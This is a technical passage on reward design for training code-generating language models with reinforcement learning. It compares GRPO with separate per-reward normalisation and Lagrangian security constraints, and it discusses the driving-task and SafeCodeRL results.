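Adding the rewards before computing advantages discards information. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that two outputs in a group with the same total always get the same advantage, even if their individual scores differ. This is why A and B are tied under the average. Also, if one of two rollouts in a group earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two.

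GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = w_1 × (r_1 − mean(r_1)) / std(r_1) + w_2 × (r_2 − mean(r_2)) / std(r_2)

Here r_1 and r_2 are the two rewards, and w_1 and w_2 are their weights. The method then rescales the results across the training batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before this rescaling, earning both rewards in the two-rollout example now gives twice the advantage of earning one.

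With T and S as the two rewards, equal weights and no penalty for code that doesn't run, ordinary GRPO gives A and B an advantage of −0.36 each. Separate normalisation gives A −0.59 and B −0.49 before the rescaling. B's advantage is slightly higher because the test scores vary a little less across the group than the security scores, so dividing each score by its own standard deviation makes a point of T count for more than a point of S. D and E remain tied.

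Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain another problem with adding the rewards before normalizing them. Each reward's effective weight becomes its chosen weight times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. A reward that varies a lot within the group therefore counts for more than the designer intended, and the effective weights change from group to group.

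Separate normalisation fixes this but can magnify trivial differences. If seven programs have a lint score of 0.98 and an eighth has 0.97, the eighth gets a normalised lint reward of −2.65. It would get the same penalty on the test reward if it failed every test and the other seven passed them all. A designer would have to give the lint score a small weight or round it.

The measured gains for code are small. When Liu and colleagues trained with all three coding rewards, normalising each reward separately lowered the share of programs with errors by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO, and the share of tests passed changed by at most 0.7 points. The evidence is better for calling software tools, where the researchers ran each method five times. Separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2 to 40.9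 percent for a 3-billion-parameter one. When the researchers instead only left out the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the required format.

### A minimum for security

All the weights so far are fixed in advance, and it is hard to know how much weight on S will produce, say, 95 percent secure programs. A constraint lets the designer set that target directly. Training then raises

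average T − λ × (share of insecure programs − d)

where d is the largest acceptable share and λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the current strength of the penalty. After each batch, the system updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (share of insecure programs − d))

If d is 5 percent, the step is 0.1, and 45 percent of programs are insecure, then λ rises by 0.04. It keeps rising while the model misses the target. Once the model meets the target, λ falls, and training can concentrate on the tests.

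At any moment this is still a weighted sum, so it can have the same faults. B, which passes every test but is insecure, earns 1 − λ. This is less than C earns once λ is above 0.5, and less than the empty function earns once λ is above 1. If the model can't meet the target with working code, λ keeps growing until training favours useless code. A second constraint, on the share of tests passed, would discourage this, though the model may be unable to meet both.

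Girgis and colleagues compared constraints with a gate on a driving task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path and scored it from 0 to 1. It scored 0 if it broke any of four rules, for example by causing a collision. In the table, the first score is for real scenes and the second for synthetic scenes that test whether the model can correct its course.

| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
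|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed equal weights, rewards added first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Gate: the score itself as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constraints, rewards added first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, rewards normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |

The gate did better than fixed equal weights, but both made the model worse than before this training. Only the constraints with separate normalisation improved both scores. When the researchers added the rewards together before normalising them, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the model still didn't reach the target. The task differs from writing code, so these results are only indirect evidence that constraints would beat a gate for secure programs.

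*SafeCodeRL* (2026) applies a constraint to code for connected devices such as sensors. Its functional score gives 0.2 for compiling, 0.3 for running, up to 0.5 for the share of tests passed, and 1 more for passing them all. Vulnerabilities have a cost of 0.2, 1 or 2 depending on their severity, and the multiplier on this cost rises when the average is above 0.15. A separate filter, called a shield, blocks listed patterns such as SQL queries built by joining text. The system gives blocked code the largest penalty and makes the model try again.

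The shield matters because the multiplier ended at only about 0.18. The security score is 1 minus the cost, so B would earn 2 + 0.18 × (1 − 2) = 1.82 if the shield didn't block it. E would earn more, at 2.18, but B would still earn nearly twice as much as C, which is safe but fails half its tests and earns 0.93. But a shield that blocks B because of its joined text could also reject a version that safely converts the prices to numbers first.

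On a security benchmark, SafeCodeRL with GPT-4o produced vulnerable code 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.6 percent for AgentCoder, another multi-agent system using the same model. On HumanEval, SafeCodeRL solved 91.4 percent of the problems and AgentCoder 90.2 percent. But GPT-4o is a closed model, and SafeCodeRL also has agents that review and rewrite the code, so the improvement may come from those revisions instead of constrained training. The vulnerability rate also counts only findings that pass the system's own audit. To isolate the effect of the constraint, the researchers would need to train the same open model once with a fixed weight and once with an adjustable one, without the agents or the shield, and test both versions with independent attacks.
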